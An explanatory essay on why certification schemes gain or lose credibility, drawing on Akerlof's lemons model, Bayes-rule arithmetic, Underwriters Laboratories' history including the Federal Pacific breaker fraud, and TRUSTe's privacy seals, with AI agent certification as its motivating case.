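# How New Certification Schemes Gain or Lose Credibility, and What This Means for AI Agent Certificates

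## What a certificate claims and when a buyer should believe it

A certificate is a statement, by a body other than the seller, that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Certificates now cover electrical goods, websites, cloud services, building materials and, most recently, AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions, such as using tools or sending messages, with little human direction). The scheme owner writes the requirements and the rules for granting and withdrawing certificates. Relying parties are the buyers, insurers, web browsers, regulators and others that act on a certificate, often without seeing the evidence behind it. They can consult an old scheme's record of how many certificates it has withdrawn and how certified products have fared. A new scheme has no such record, so its first certificates amount to a claim by the issuer.

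### Why buyers want certificates

The usual economic explanation comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars, where lemons are the bad ones. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. Average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the next-best cars leave the market too. In Akerlof's numerical example, nothing sells. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both better off. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of p, so nobody buys.

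Akerlof describes several institutions that counter the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by not buying it again. Licences and diplomas certify quality directly, but only if people trust whoever grants them. Akerlof noted that schools can show employers who has talent, but that the certifying establishment "must be credible". A buyer who cannot judge the car has to judge the certifier instead, which is easier only if the certifier has a track record or someone else checks it.

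*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. Buyers who cannot tell a carefully built system from an imitation with the same marketing discount all claims equally, so a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more for them. Honest disclosure does little to solve this, because a firm that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses. A rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk, and readers cannot verify either firm's claims. The paper argues for independent certification and was published by a body called the Digital Trust Council, so it is unsurprising that its diagnosis supports that remedy. However, an experiment gives the underlying mechanism some support. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants chose whether to rely on AI systems drawn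 from a pool that contained lemons. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems and markedly improved results, although even full disclosure left them relying on AI less than they should have. The paper's conclusions are about enforceable disclosure rules. Voluntary certificates are weaker because each seller decides whether to apply.

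### Who states what, and who checks whom

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the standard terms. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, which can be any needs or expectations that somebody has stated. The assessor selects samples or other material, tests, inspects or audits them, then reviews the results and decides whether they demonstrate that the requirements are met. The last step, attestation, is issuing a statement based on that decision.

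The name for the statement depends on who makes it. A seller attesting to its own product makes a declaration, or self-declaration, even if an outside consultant did the work under the seller's control. Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A customer who audits its own supplier is a second party, and ISO/IEC has no special word for the resulting statement. Accreditation is third-party attestation about the assessor, formally showing that a certifier, laboratory or similar body is competent and impartial and works consistently.

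ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it judges, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, can therefore still be a third party as long as those companies do not control it. The word "third-party" on a certificate does not establish that the certifier is objective.

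For a common certificate, such as one to the quality-management standard ISO 9001, the chain of checking runs upwards like this:

| Body | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Meets the requirements and applies for the certificate | The certifier, through its auditors |
| Certifier | Decides, issues the certificate under its own name and answers for it | The national accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation |
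| National accreditation body | Judges whether certifiers are competent and impartial | Fellow accreditation bodies, through peer evaluation |

ISO is missing from the chain because it only writes the standards. People often see "ISO 9001" on a certificate and assume ISO issued it, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and recognise one another's work under an agreement that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run since 1 January 2026. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) explains that it replaced two older organisations.

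Many certificates are issued without accreditation, which is voluntary. ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Definitions of accreditation also vary. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body may draw its authority from government, but also from contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner. The European Union's definition, which European Accreditation reproduces from Regulation 765/2008, covers only attestation by a national accreditation body. An "accredited auditor" may therefore have satisfied a national authority, or only the company that owns the scheme. ISO/IEC also allows a certifier to own the scheme, in which case the same organisation writes the requirements and decides who has met them.

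Accountants have their own meaning for "attestation", and a SOC 2 report is an attestation report in that sense. Many companies ask for one from firms that handle their data. A certified public accountant examines the firm's controls under the American accounting profession's attestation standards. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes the report as assurance for the customers of the examined company. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, points out that the accountant gives an opinion and no governing body grants a badge, though people often say "SOC 2 certified".

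A certificate's scope is the product, version, functions and period that the assessor examined. Surveillance is the repetition of checks after the grant, without which a certificate describes only the past. If the checks fail, the issuer can suspend the certificate or withdraw it, which is called revocation. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies digital identity services, audits certificate holders every year and removes its mark when necessary. Its treasurer, Renee Hunter, told a workshop that the mark covers "a specific, defined service scope" and not the whole company, and that certification cannot guarantee that a vendor is immune to fraud, breach or failure, as reported in Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning*. ISO/IEC likewise states that the assurance in a certificate does not, of itself, carry any contractual or legal guarantee.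 A bare certificate gives the buyer information but leaves them with the risk, unlike Akerlof's guarantee, which moves the risk to the seller.

### How much a buyer learns

How good that information is can be put in a formula. Call a seller sound if its product really has the quality the buyer cares about. Then:

> odds that a certified seller is sound = odds before certification × (share of sound sellers that apply ÷ share of unsound sellers that apply) × (pass rate of sound applicants ÷ pass rate of unsound applicants)

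The odds that a seller is sound are the chance that it is sound divided by the chance that it isn't, so if 60% of sellers are sound, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. It has two ratios because a seller must apply for a certificate and then pass. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applies the same rule to the seals that websites display to reassure visitors, and shows that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound sellers are more likely to hold it than unsound ones.

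Suppose there are 1,000 sellers, 600 sound and 400 unsound. All of them apply for a certificate, and the test passes 90% of the sound sellers and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 540 sound and 120 unsound sellers are certified, so a certified seller is sound with probability 540/660, or 82%. The formula gives the same result, with odds of 1.5 × 1 × 3 = 4.5. Now suppose the test stays the same but only a quarter of the sound sellers apply, perhaps because they already have good reputations, while three-quarters of the unsound ones do. Then 150 sound and 300 unsound sellers apply, 135 and 90 pass, and the probability falls to 135/225, or 60%. That is the share of sound sellers overall, so the buyer learns nothing from the certificate even though the test is just as accurate.

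| Who applies, and what the test does | Sound holders | Unsound holders | Certified sellers that are sound | Uncertified sellers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apply; 90% of sound and 30% of unsound pass | 540 | 120 | 82% | 18% |
| 25% of sound and 75% of unsound apply; same test | 135 | 90 | 60% | 60% |
| 10% of sound and 75% of unsound apply; same test | 54 | 90 | 38% | 64% |
| 25% of sound and 75% of unsound apply; only 5% of unsound pass | 135 | 15 | 90% | 55% |

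In the third row, certified sellers are less likely to be sound than uncertified ones, so a buyer would do better to choose a seller without the certificate. The fourth row has the same lopsided mix of applicants as the second, but a stricter test makes up for it. Nearly all of the improvement comes from failing more unsound sellers. Raising the pass rate of sound applicants from 90% to 100% multiplies the odds that a certified seller is sound by only 1.1, whereas cutting the pass rate of unsound applicants from 30% to 5% multiplies them by six. A certifier that advertises how easily good companies pass is therefore giving buyers the less useful of the two pass rates.

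How far a buyer should trust a certified seller also depends on how many sellers are sound to begin with. If only 20% are sound and everyone applies, a seller that passes the 90/30 test has a 43% chance of being sound. That is more than double the chance before certification, but the seller is still more likely to be unsound than sound. If 95% are sound, the same test raises the chance to only about 98%, which may not justify the fee.

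Pass rates are also less fixed than they appear in the table, because a seller who fails can try another certifier. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) report in *Fear of Rejection?* that scientific journals, bond-rating agencies and organic-food certifiers usually don't disclose rejections. In their model, sellers apply first to a demanding certifier and, if rejected, move to an easier one. As more sellers do this, buyers who understand the process come to see the easier certificate as a sign of rejection elsewhere. If every seller tries up to three certifiers, each running the 90/30 test with independent results, about 66% of unsound sellers and nearly all sound ones end up with a certificate. The probability that a certified seller is sound then drops from 82% to 70%, even though no certifier has lowered its standard.

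Certifiers decide what to reveal partly on commercial grounds. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in one class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. In the same model, competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Farhi and colleagues are less optimistic about competition, because the seller usually picks the certifier, who must then please sellers before buyers. The two results rest on different assumptions, and there is no reason to expect either to hold everywhere.

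The formula treats sellers as sound or unsound from the start, but some become sound in order to pass. Hunter claims this happens with Kantara's assessments, which force companies to document and defend their controls. Where this happens, certification increases the number of sound sellers as well as identifying them. The formula also defines soundness by what the buyer needs, whereas a certifier tests the scheme's requirements. If those leave out something the buyer cares about, sellers who lack it can pass a strict and honest test.

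### How a new scheme comes to be believed

When a scheme starts, outsiders know none of the four rates. They can read the requirements, but these don't show how many unsound sellers get through. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (April 2026), by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, discusses a scheme that a startup launched in 2025. It opens, "New certifications start as claims and earn credibility through cycles of scrutiny." On this view, a new certification's credibility settles over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers become more careful.

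A new certificate's credibility may settle at a low level. Vendors may learn to build better products or merely to satisfy auditors, and auditors can compete on rigour or on speed and price. Careful buyers are the most likely to make certificates more credible, because they lose when a certificate is worthless.

Edelman describes the opposite path, in which a scheme gains credibility early from reputable first members and the average quality of certificate holders then falls. If buyers learn slowly, less reputable sellers can join and profit from the scheme's good name until buyers notice the decline. Once buyers learn to ignore the certificate, sellers should stop paying for it, but the scheme can last if enough buyers never notice.

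Both accounts describe what happens after launch, and outsiders can test them without the scheme owner's cooperation. A certificate is informative only if certified sellers are sound more often than uncertified ones. Edelman shows that this is equivalent to the condition on certification rates, but it is easier to check, and anyone with an independent measure of quality can do so. A back-check, a second and independent test of something an auditor has already passed, can also estimate how often unsound products get through. If Zeltser is right, such checks should be followed by stricter testing, revocations or new rules, and then by better results. If a scheme follows Edelman's account, results should get worse while sellers keep buying the certificate.

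## Underwriters Laboratories: a safety mark founded by insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American testing organisation whose initials, set in a circle, appear on billions of products a year, from toasters to fire doors. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who paid when a faulty device burned a building down. AIUC, the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, cites this history as its precedent.

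Most accounts of the early years come from UL itself. The fullest is Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), which has an introduction by Merrill and was copyrighted by UL. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016) is an authorised history that draws on Brearley. Both are useful for dates, procedures and counts, but their stories of grateful manufacturers need more caution.

### From a fire station to a national laboratory

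Merrill was inspecting electrical installations for Boston's fire insurers when he proposed a laboratory to test new devices before they went on sale. They turned him down. Chicago's insurers then hired him to inspect the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. They had considered refusing to insure the fair, and went ahead partly because of his inspections.

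Merrill stayed in Chicago and set up a laboratory above a fire-insurance patrol's stable, with about $350 of equipment, a helper and a clerk. Two regional insurers' associations paid for it. The first official test, in March 1894, was of an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it would not burn but soaked up water, so it was unsuitable as electrical insulation. In 1895 his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The laboratory had done 1,000 tests by the end of its first five years, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

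Brearley wrote that the insurers founded the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest". They needed to know how dangerous a device was in order to set premiums. Unlike the backers of most certifiers, they also paid for the fires if the laboratory passed a dangerous device, so they had a strong reason to want unsound products to fail.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute, and in 1903 it gave a larger sum that paid for a fireproof headquarters. Early generators for acetylene, a gas people burned for light, tended to explode, and insurers' engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta were publishing conflicting reports on them. The Board concentrated the testing in Chicago. A manufacturer whose generator failed there could no longer seek a more favorable result from the same insurers in another city, the kind of shopping around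 that Farhi and colleagues describe.

Insurers funded UL for a little over twenty years. UL separated its finances from the National Board in 1917 (Wernick's account implies 1916) and from then on relied on manufacturers' fees. Both sides had reasons to want this. Merrill thought outsiders saw the laboratory as serving the Board's agenda, and he objected to press notices that exaggerated the Board's contributions. The Board worried about lawsuits, and one of its officials, C.F. Shallcross, wrote of the need to keep it out of "the wire controversy, the hose suit, and the Milburn Acetylene suit".

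Manufacturers had come to pay for the testing behind the insurers' mark, which gave UL a conflict of interest. UL limited that conflict by charging the fee whether a product passed or failed. This removed any reward for passing a particular product, though UL still had an interest in keeping the client. Around 1916 about half of the products submitted passed, so UL was refusing its mark to many paying customers.

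### How a product won the label and kept it

A manufacturer sent in a description of its device, and UL told it how many samples to submit. The engineers then tried to break them. They worked switches 6,000 times, and they heated safes for an hour and dropped them 30 feet onto bricks. They wanted to reproduce unlikely conditions as well as ordinary ones because careless people would own the products. In 1916 the average test took a month.

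UL's engineers also commented on designs, and Brearley credited this advice with part of the success of hundreds of products. But according to UL's later history, the laboratory prided itself on not acting as a consultant to manufacturers whose products had failed. Both accounts can be true if the advice came before the formal test. Even so, engineers who have suggested a change are poorly placed to judge the result. After four engineers proposed modifications to a device and it passed, its manufacturer gave each of them a thousand-dollar watch. They handed the watches to UL's president, who made the manufacturer take them back.

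The engineers reported their findings to a Council of outside experts, many of them from insurance, and the Council made the final decision. It had 22 members in 1914, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. If the Council agreed with the findings, UL added the product to a published list. The first such list appeared in 1898.

Merrill thought a list based on samples was worth little by itself. He explained why in a 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire-safety codes (reprinted in Schulte, 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). Customers buy what the factory makes after the sample passes, and a manufacturer whose rivals are cutting costs is under pressure to cut them too. Merrill called reliance on a single test or series of tests a fallacy, "unjust both to the maker and the user". He argued that with continuing inspection, manufacturers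 no longer had to let quality slip to compete.

UL's oldest form of follow-up was re-examination, in which it tested a listed product again at least once a year. This applied to acetylene generators and fire pumps. A stricter inspection service, which UL billed monthly, covered sprinklers and other goods that could not easily carry a label.

The label service, which Brearley dates to 1906, went furthest:

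1. An engineer visited the factory to check that it could make the device in commercial quantities.
2. UL appointed a local inspector and wrote a handbook prescribing every check. The manufacturer received a copy.
3. The inspector compared the first batch with the handbook, item by item, and only then did UL hand over any labels.
4. Inspectors came back regularly, preferably when goods were ready to ship and sometimes without warning.
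5. The manufacturer could not alter the design, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting UL.

The last rule limited the label to one version of a product from one factory. For fire hose, inspectors examined and tested every section.

In some industries UL also obtained labelled goods after long use, retested them and tabulated the faults each month. This was close to a back-check, except that UL was checking its own inspectors and relied on manufacturers to cooperate. By 1914, UL did 60% of its work outside its own plant, and its inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, as often as daily where necessary.

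| Period | UL labels or marks used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the label service | A few thousand | Schulte |
| 1912 | About 30 million | Schulte |
| 1913 | About 40 million | Schulte |
| 1915 | 50 million | Brearley |
| 1922 | 50 million a month | Brearley |
| 1998 | More than 14 billion | Wernick |

### Why manufacturers wanted it

The counts measure demand for the label, which came first from insurers. Property owners wanted it too, because using listed products might lower their premiums. Dealers also came to value it. Brearley recounts that at a Brooklyn auction in 1922, an auctioneer told about fifty electrical dealers that a case of receptacles was approved, and the lot sold for ten dollars a hundred. When the buyer found that the receptacles were not on UL's list, the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was four dollars. The story comes from UL's own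 book and concerns one case of goods, but in that sale the listing was worth six dollars a hundred.

The strongest demand for UL's label came from codes and inspectors. The National Fire Protection Association, of which Merrill had been president, wrote UL's data into its codes and standards. Under a 1914 agreement between the Association, the National Board and UL, only UL judged whether devices were technically suitable. States and cities adopted the National Electrical Code, in whole or in part, and their inspectors treated a UL listing as evidence that equipment complied. Eventually a maker of household circuit breakers could not sell them without the label, because inspectors would reject the installation.

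Certification of such products was officially voluntary but required in practice, which removed one problem described in the previous section. When every seller must apply, unsound sellers can't be overrepresented among the applicants. The label's value then depends entirely on how many unsound products the laboratory rejects.

Not all manufacturers welcomed this. Besides the lawsuits, Brearley describes a manufacturer with twelve plants in the label service who thought its visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. The inspectors found that plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He took three years to fix everything, and afterwards used the service to check on his own staff. Some sprinkler makers had changed their minds earlier. Merrill remembered sitting up at night to make his first sprinkler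 report "as nearly bombproof as we could", but the manufacturers he had criticised called on him and started making improvements. These recollections come from the side that won, so they are weak evidence of how most manufacturers felt, but they suggest that some changed their minds because the inspectors found real faults.

### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker trips, cutting off the current, when too much flows through it. Under UL's standard, a household breaker must trip within a set time at 135% of its rated current. For years Federal Pacific Electric, a New Jersey company, put UL labels on breakers that often failed to trip in that time.

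In *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024), Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who has spent decades investigating the breakers, explains how the cheating happened. Federal Pacific's employees ran the tests for both the original listing and the later checks at the company's premises, while a UL inspector watched. UL said it did not know about the cheating. According to an earlier edition (2007), a major part of the fraud took place during the follow-up factory inspections, which Merrill had considered indispensable. WNBC (2012) reported Aronstein's account that employees used a remote control to trip breakers that had failed to trip by themselves.

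Pressure from outside UL made the matter public. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, began examining circuit breakers in about 1978. Friedman, in *Exxon Buys A Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok® Panel Scandal*, summarises a July 1980 Business Week report that UL changed its test procedures after the Commission raised concerns about fire, and then withdrew nearly 400 breaker labels.

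Reliance Electric, which had bought Federal Pacific in 1979, ran its own tests and found a possible defect. It announced that the UL labels for most of Federal Pacific's breakers appeared to have been "obtained through improper practices" (InspectAPedia, *Reliance Electric Co. Press Release cites Product Defects, Improper Practices*). In a 1982 filing with the securities regulator, quoted in Friedman's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, Reliance said the deception had gone on "for many years".

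Reliance was in litigation with Federal Pacific's previous owner at the time and stood to gain from the accusation. But in a class action in which Reliance was a defendant, a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had broken the state's Consumer Fraud Act by cheating in tests to get UL approval (InspectAPedia, *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*).

A laboratory working for the Commission tested 122 two-pole breakers, the kind that feeds a clothes dryer. At 135% of rated current, 51% failed to trip with one pole loaded at a time, and 25% failed with both loaded. Aronstein and a colleague later tested 718 two-pole breakers, many of them from homes. About 40% failed to trip at 135% of rated current, and 8% either jammed or did not trip at twice that rating. Age may explain some of the later failures, but the earlier tests had found much the same problem.

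Withdrawing a label does not remove products already installed, and millions of homes still have these breakers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983) confirmed that the breakers failed UL's calibration tests but closed its investigation because it could not link the failures to a hazard. Reliance maintained that the breakers would trip at most overloads, and that the currents at which they would not trip were too low to heat household wiring dangerously. The Commission estimated that collecting enough data to settle the point would cost several million dollars, out of an annual budget of $34 million.

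Many people read the announcement as a finding that the breakers were safe. In 2011 the Commission added a note saying it had not determined whether they were safe. The New Jersey case ended in 2008 with $500 for each homeowner who was the original owner of a panel.

### Labelled products that failed

Federal Pacific had cheated on UL's tests. A 1999 Washington Post investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests*, described other products that failed in use even though their makers had, as far as anyone knew, passed the tests honestly.

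The worst case was the Omega fire sprinkler. UL approved it without considering how the sprinkler's key components would react over time with chemicals common in sprinkler water. The defect came to light only when sprinklers failed in two fires. More than fifteen years after the first approval, investigators put the failure rate at 30%. UL attributed the failures to bad installation and local water for more than two years, and dropped that explanation after the Commission accused it of misleading the public.

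Other failures also came from tests that did not reflect ordinary use. More than 350 smoke detectors had failed to sound in house fires, but the roughly one-third that manufacturers retested passed a UL smoke test. UL tested pop-up toasters without food, although bagels and pastries were getting stuck and catching fire. When halogen lamps started fires, UL recommended weaker bulbs and then warning labels. The Commission found that the weaker bulbs caused fires too, and UL took two more years to adopt a tougher test.

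Critics blamed UL's finances, since over 90% of its revenue came from companies paying for tests. They also complained that UL rarely tested products after they left the factory. Merrill had told his audience in 1914 that UL was doing such testing for a number of industries.

Debra Rade, UL's chief legal officer, replied that very few of the 17,000 kinds of product it tested presented a substantial hazard, and that UL acted as soon as it learned of a problem. The halogen and Omega cases count against the second claim. The first claim is harder to judge, because a collection of bad cases doesn't show how often listed products fail overall. Even Aronstein, one of UL's most persistent critics, told the newspaper that a marked product was "probably safer than if UL were not around".

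### Rival laboratories and shareholders

UL now competes with other laboratories. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, set up a programme under which any qualified laboratory can apply for recognition to test equipment for workplace use. UL has to apply too, and the Federal Register (1995) records its request to renew recognition for five of its sites. The programme therefore placed UL under outside oversight, much as accreditation does for other certifiers, and let manufacturers choose which laboratory to pay.

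The manufacturer makes the choice without the people who rely on the mark. Aronstein and Carrier (2018), in *Molded Case Circuit Breakers*, point out that inspectors, installers and the public take a recognised laboratory's logo as assurance that every breaker carrying it will work. The manufacturer pays the laboratory for the listing, the factory inspections and the labels. Aronstein and Carrier identify an incentive to be lenient, but they do not establish that competition has lowered standards.

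For most of its history UL was a nonprofit, a status that a 1954 ruling by the tax authorities upheld. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, which now trades as UL Solutions and listed its shares in New York in 2024. A nonprofit sister organisation that writes the UL standards kept control of the company at the listing, so the scheme owner has a financial stake in how much certification the certifier sells. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes the research body, the third part of the group, as guided by the same safety mission for more than 130 years.

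### How many fires it prevented

Brearley said it was "well within the truth" that UL's engineers and inspectors saved thousands of lives a year, but gave no count or method. The 2016 history credits UL with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths. Accounts of UL's founding also differ. UL Research Institutes states that the 1893 fair ran without a major electrical fire, while the authorised history mentions persistent electrical fires that inspectors kept to a minimum. Neither account compares the fair with a similar one that had no inspections.

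UL's test records are stronger evidence. Its engineers found, for example, that ordinary plaster on wooden lath resisted a fully developed fire for about five minutes, and that the most common substitute lasted less than two. Builders and insurers could use such results to choose materials, but the records don't show how many did, or how many buildings survived because of it.

We also can't tell from national totals whether UL reduced fire losses. In 1921, after UL had been testing for 27 years, fires in the United States destroyed nearly $500 million of property, a loss that UL's vice president Alvah Small called "utterly disgraceful". The losses might have been greater without UL.

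The asbestos paper from 1894 shows the danger of judging safety only by fires. According to Underwriters Laboratories' history, UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools because it resisted fire. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The tests were right about its fire resistance but did not cover lung disease.

The most specific estimate of what UL's requirements are worth comes from a product that evaded them, Federal Pacific's circuit breakers. *Estimating Fire Losses Associated With Circuit Breaker Malfunction* (Aronstein and Lowry, 2012) combines test results for defective breakers with national fire statistics. Using this method, Aronstein estimates that the Federal Pacific breakers cause about 2,800 fires, 116 injuries and 13 deaths a year. Homes with these breakers have roughly 20% more electrical fires than homes whose breakers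 work properly. If that is right, breakers that meet the standard prevent many fires. He describes the figures as correct in magnitude but not exact, and they are hard to check against individual fires because investigators seldom establish whether a breaker tripped.

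## TRUSTe and Energy Star: marks granted on the applicant's word

UL labeled a product only after its engineers had tried to break it. Two American schemes of the 1990s skipped such testing for most applicants. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and relied heavily on what the sites reported about themselves. Energy Star, the federal government's label for efficient appliances, let most manufacturers certify their own products. After outsiders exposed weaknesses in both schemes, Energy Star's managers made laboratory testing compulsory, and they now publish how many products fail. TRUSTe changed some procedures, but regulators accused it in 2014 and again in 2017 of neglecting its checks.

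### What TRUSTe checked and who paid

TRUSTe started in California in June 1997 as a nonprofit. According to Edelman, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, was threatening to write privacy rules, and TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that preferred private certification. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

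At first a website qualified for TRUSTe's seal by having a privacy policy, whatever the policy permitted. Later it also had to disclose what personal information it collected and how it used that information, offer users some choice, and answer complaints through a process called Watchdog. These rules were mostly about disclosure, and one certified site, MaxMoolah, had a policy that let it share users' email addresses with other companies. Other rules repeated duties websites already had, such as letting people unsubscribe from marketing email, as federal law required.

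Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for its seal. Edelman noted that TRUSTe earned a fee by certifying a site and nothing by refusing one, whereas UL charged manufacturers whether their products passed or failed. He described a small staff that depended on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. The FTC later gave a fuller list of TRUSTe's methods, including scanning software, interviews and manual reviews of websites, so TRUSTe did some checking of its own. But TRUSTe reported revoking only two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about certified sites and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

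Websites had reason to think the seal influenced visitors. Realty Tracker, a property site, said in a TRUSTe case study that registrations rose after it displayed the seal. A site could also test this by showing the seal to a random half of its visitors. However, TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

### Edelman's half a million websites

For his study, first posted in 2006, Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that neither TRUSTe nor the websites controlled. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots tested websites. The robots entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. They downloaded programs, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. They also looked for excessive pop-ups, scams, attempts to exploit security flaws and links to other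 bad sites.

He then checked about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large internet provider, against the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine. BBBOnLine was the privacy seal of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about local businesses.

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 | 284 |
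| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 | 3 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

If TRUSTe's members had failed SiteAdvisor's tests at the same rate as other popular sites, about 23 of them would have failed instead of 50. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing TRUSTe's logo.

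TRUSTe's members were mostly busy commercial sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test than a page of plain text does. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin, and this held after he controlled for traffic and type of web address. The case for BBBOnLine is weaker than its 1% figure suggests. It had only three bad sites, so its difference from the rest of the web was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate turned negative but was also not significant.

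Edelman also recovered old TRUSTe membership lists from the Internet Archive to see whether the seal had declined. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 5.4% figure covers only members on the list of popular sites. Compared with the 2.5% for other popular sites, TRUSTe's early members look slightly better and its later ones worse, as Edelman's theory predicts when buyers learn slowly. The early figures are rough because he rated every member by its behaviour around 2006. A site that became untrustworthy in 2005 therefore also counts as untrustworthy in 1999, and untrustworthy sites that had closed by 2006 probably aren't counted.

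### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and accused it of erring on the side of calling sites untrustworthy.

The complaint about SiteAdvisor has some merit, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct and do not know the rules. He had also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The 12% figure does not help TRUSTe much, because it covers good and bad applicants together. The claim about changes is better evidence for TRUSTe, since some sites may have improved to pass, but TRUSTe did not say how large the changes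 were.

Edelman named four TRUSTe members that most users would not want to deal with. One was Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and reinstall itself after removal. Another, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and one address submitted to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe answered that both had left the programme. It said it had listed the third, FunWebProducts, by mistake, and that the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its tracking software to a new certification for downloads.

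Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that MaxMoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. The longest of the mistaken listings had lasted at least 17 months. TRUSTe's Carolyn Hodge wrote below the company's reply that some companies were no longer members "because Ben pointed out" the problem. TRUSTe did act on evidence, but an outsider had to collect it.

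The Webhancer answer also showed that TRUSTe had certified the website but not the software it distributed, which did the tracking. Few visitors could have known about this limit.

The two sides also gave different but possibly compatible accounts of how TRUSTe handled Gratis Internet, a company that sold 7.2 million users' details in violation of its own privacy policy. Edelman's paper reports that TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004, after users complained, and cleared it. TRUSTe cited the case as a success because it had publicly expelled Gratis before New York's attorney general sued the company.

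### The reviews TRUSTe skipped

Edelman had measured the quality of TRUSTe's members, while the FTC's case, announced in November 2014, was about TRUSTe's monitoring of them after certification. TRUSTe stated in its programme requirements that it recertified every member each year. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) that TRUSTe skipped the annual review over 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013.

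TRUSTe (2014) said the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due in the period, and that all of them involved clients on multi-year contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said over 90% of those clients had signed for two years, so most had a review every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). That makes the lapse smaller than the number alone suggests. But TRUSTe had presented the annual review as its way of catching changes in a website's ownership, advertising and use of personal data, all of which can happen within a year. *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014) called annual recertification "a cornerstone" of the service.

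The second charge was less serious but is better evidence of how closely TRUSTe read the policies it certified. While it was a nonprofit, TRUSTe required members to say so in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 and told its clients, but some left the statement in until 2013, and TRUSTe kept recertifying them even though their policies misdescribed TRUSTe itself.

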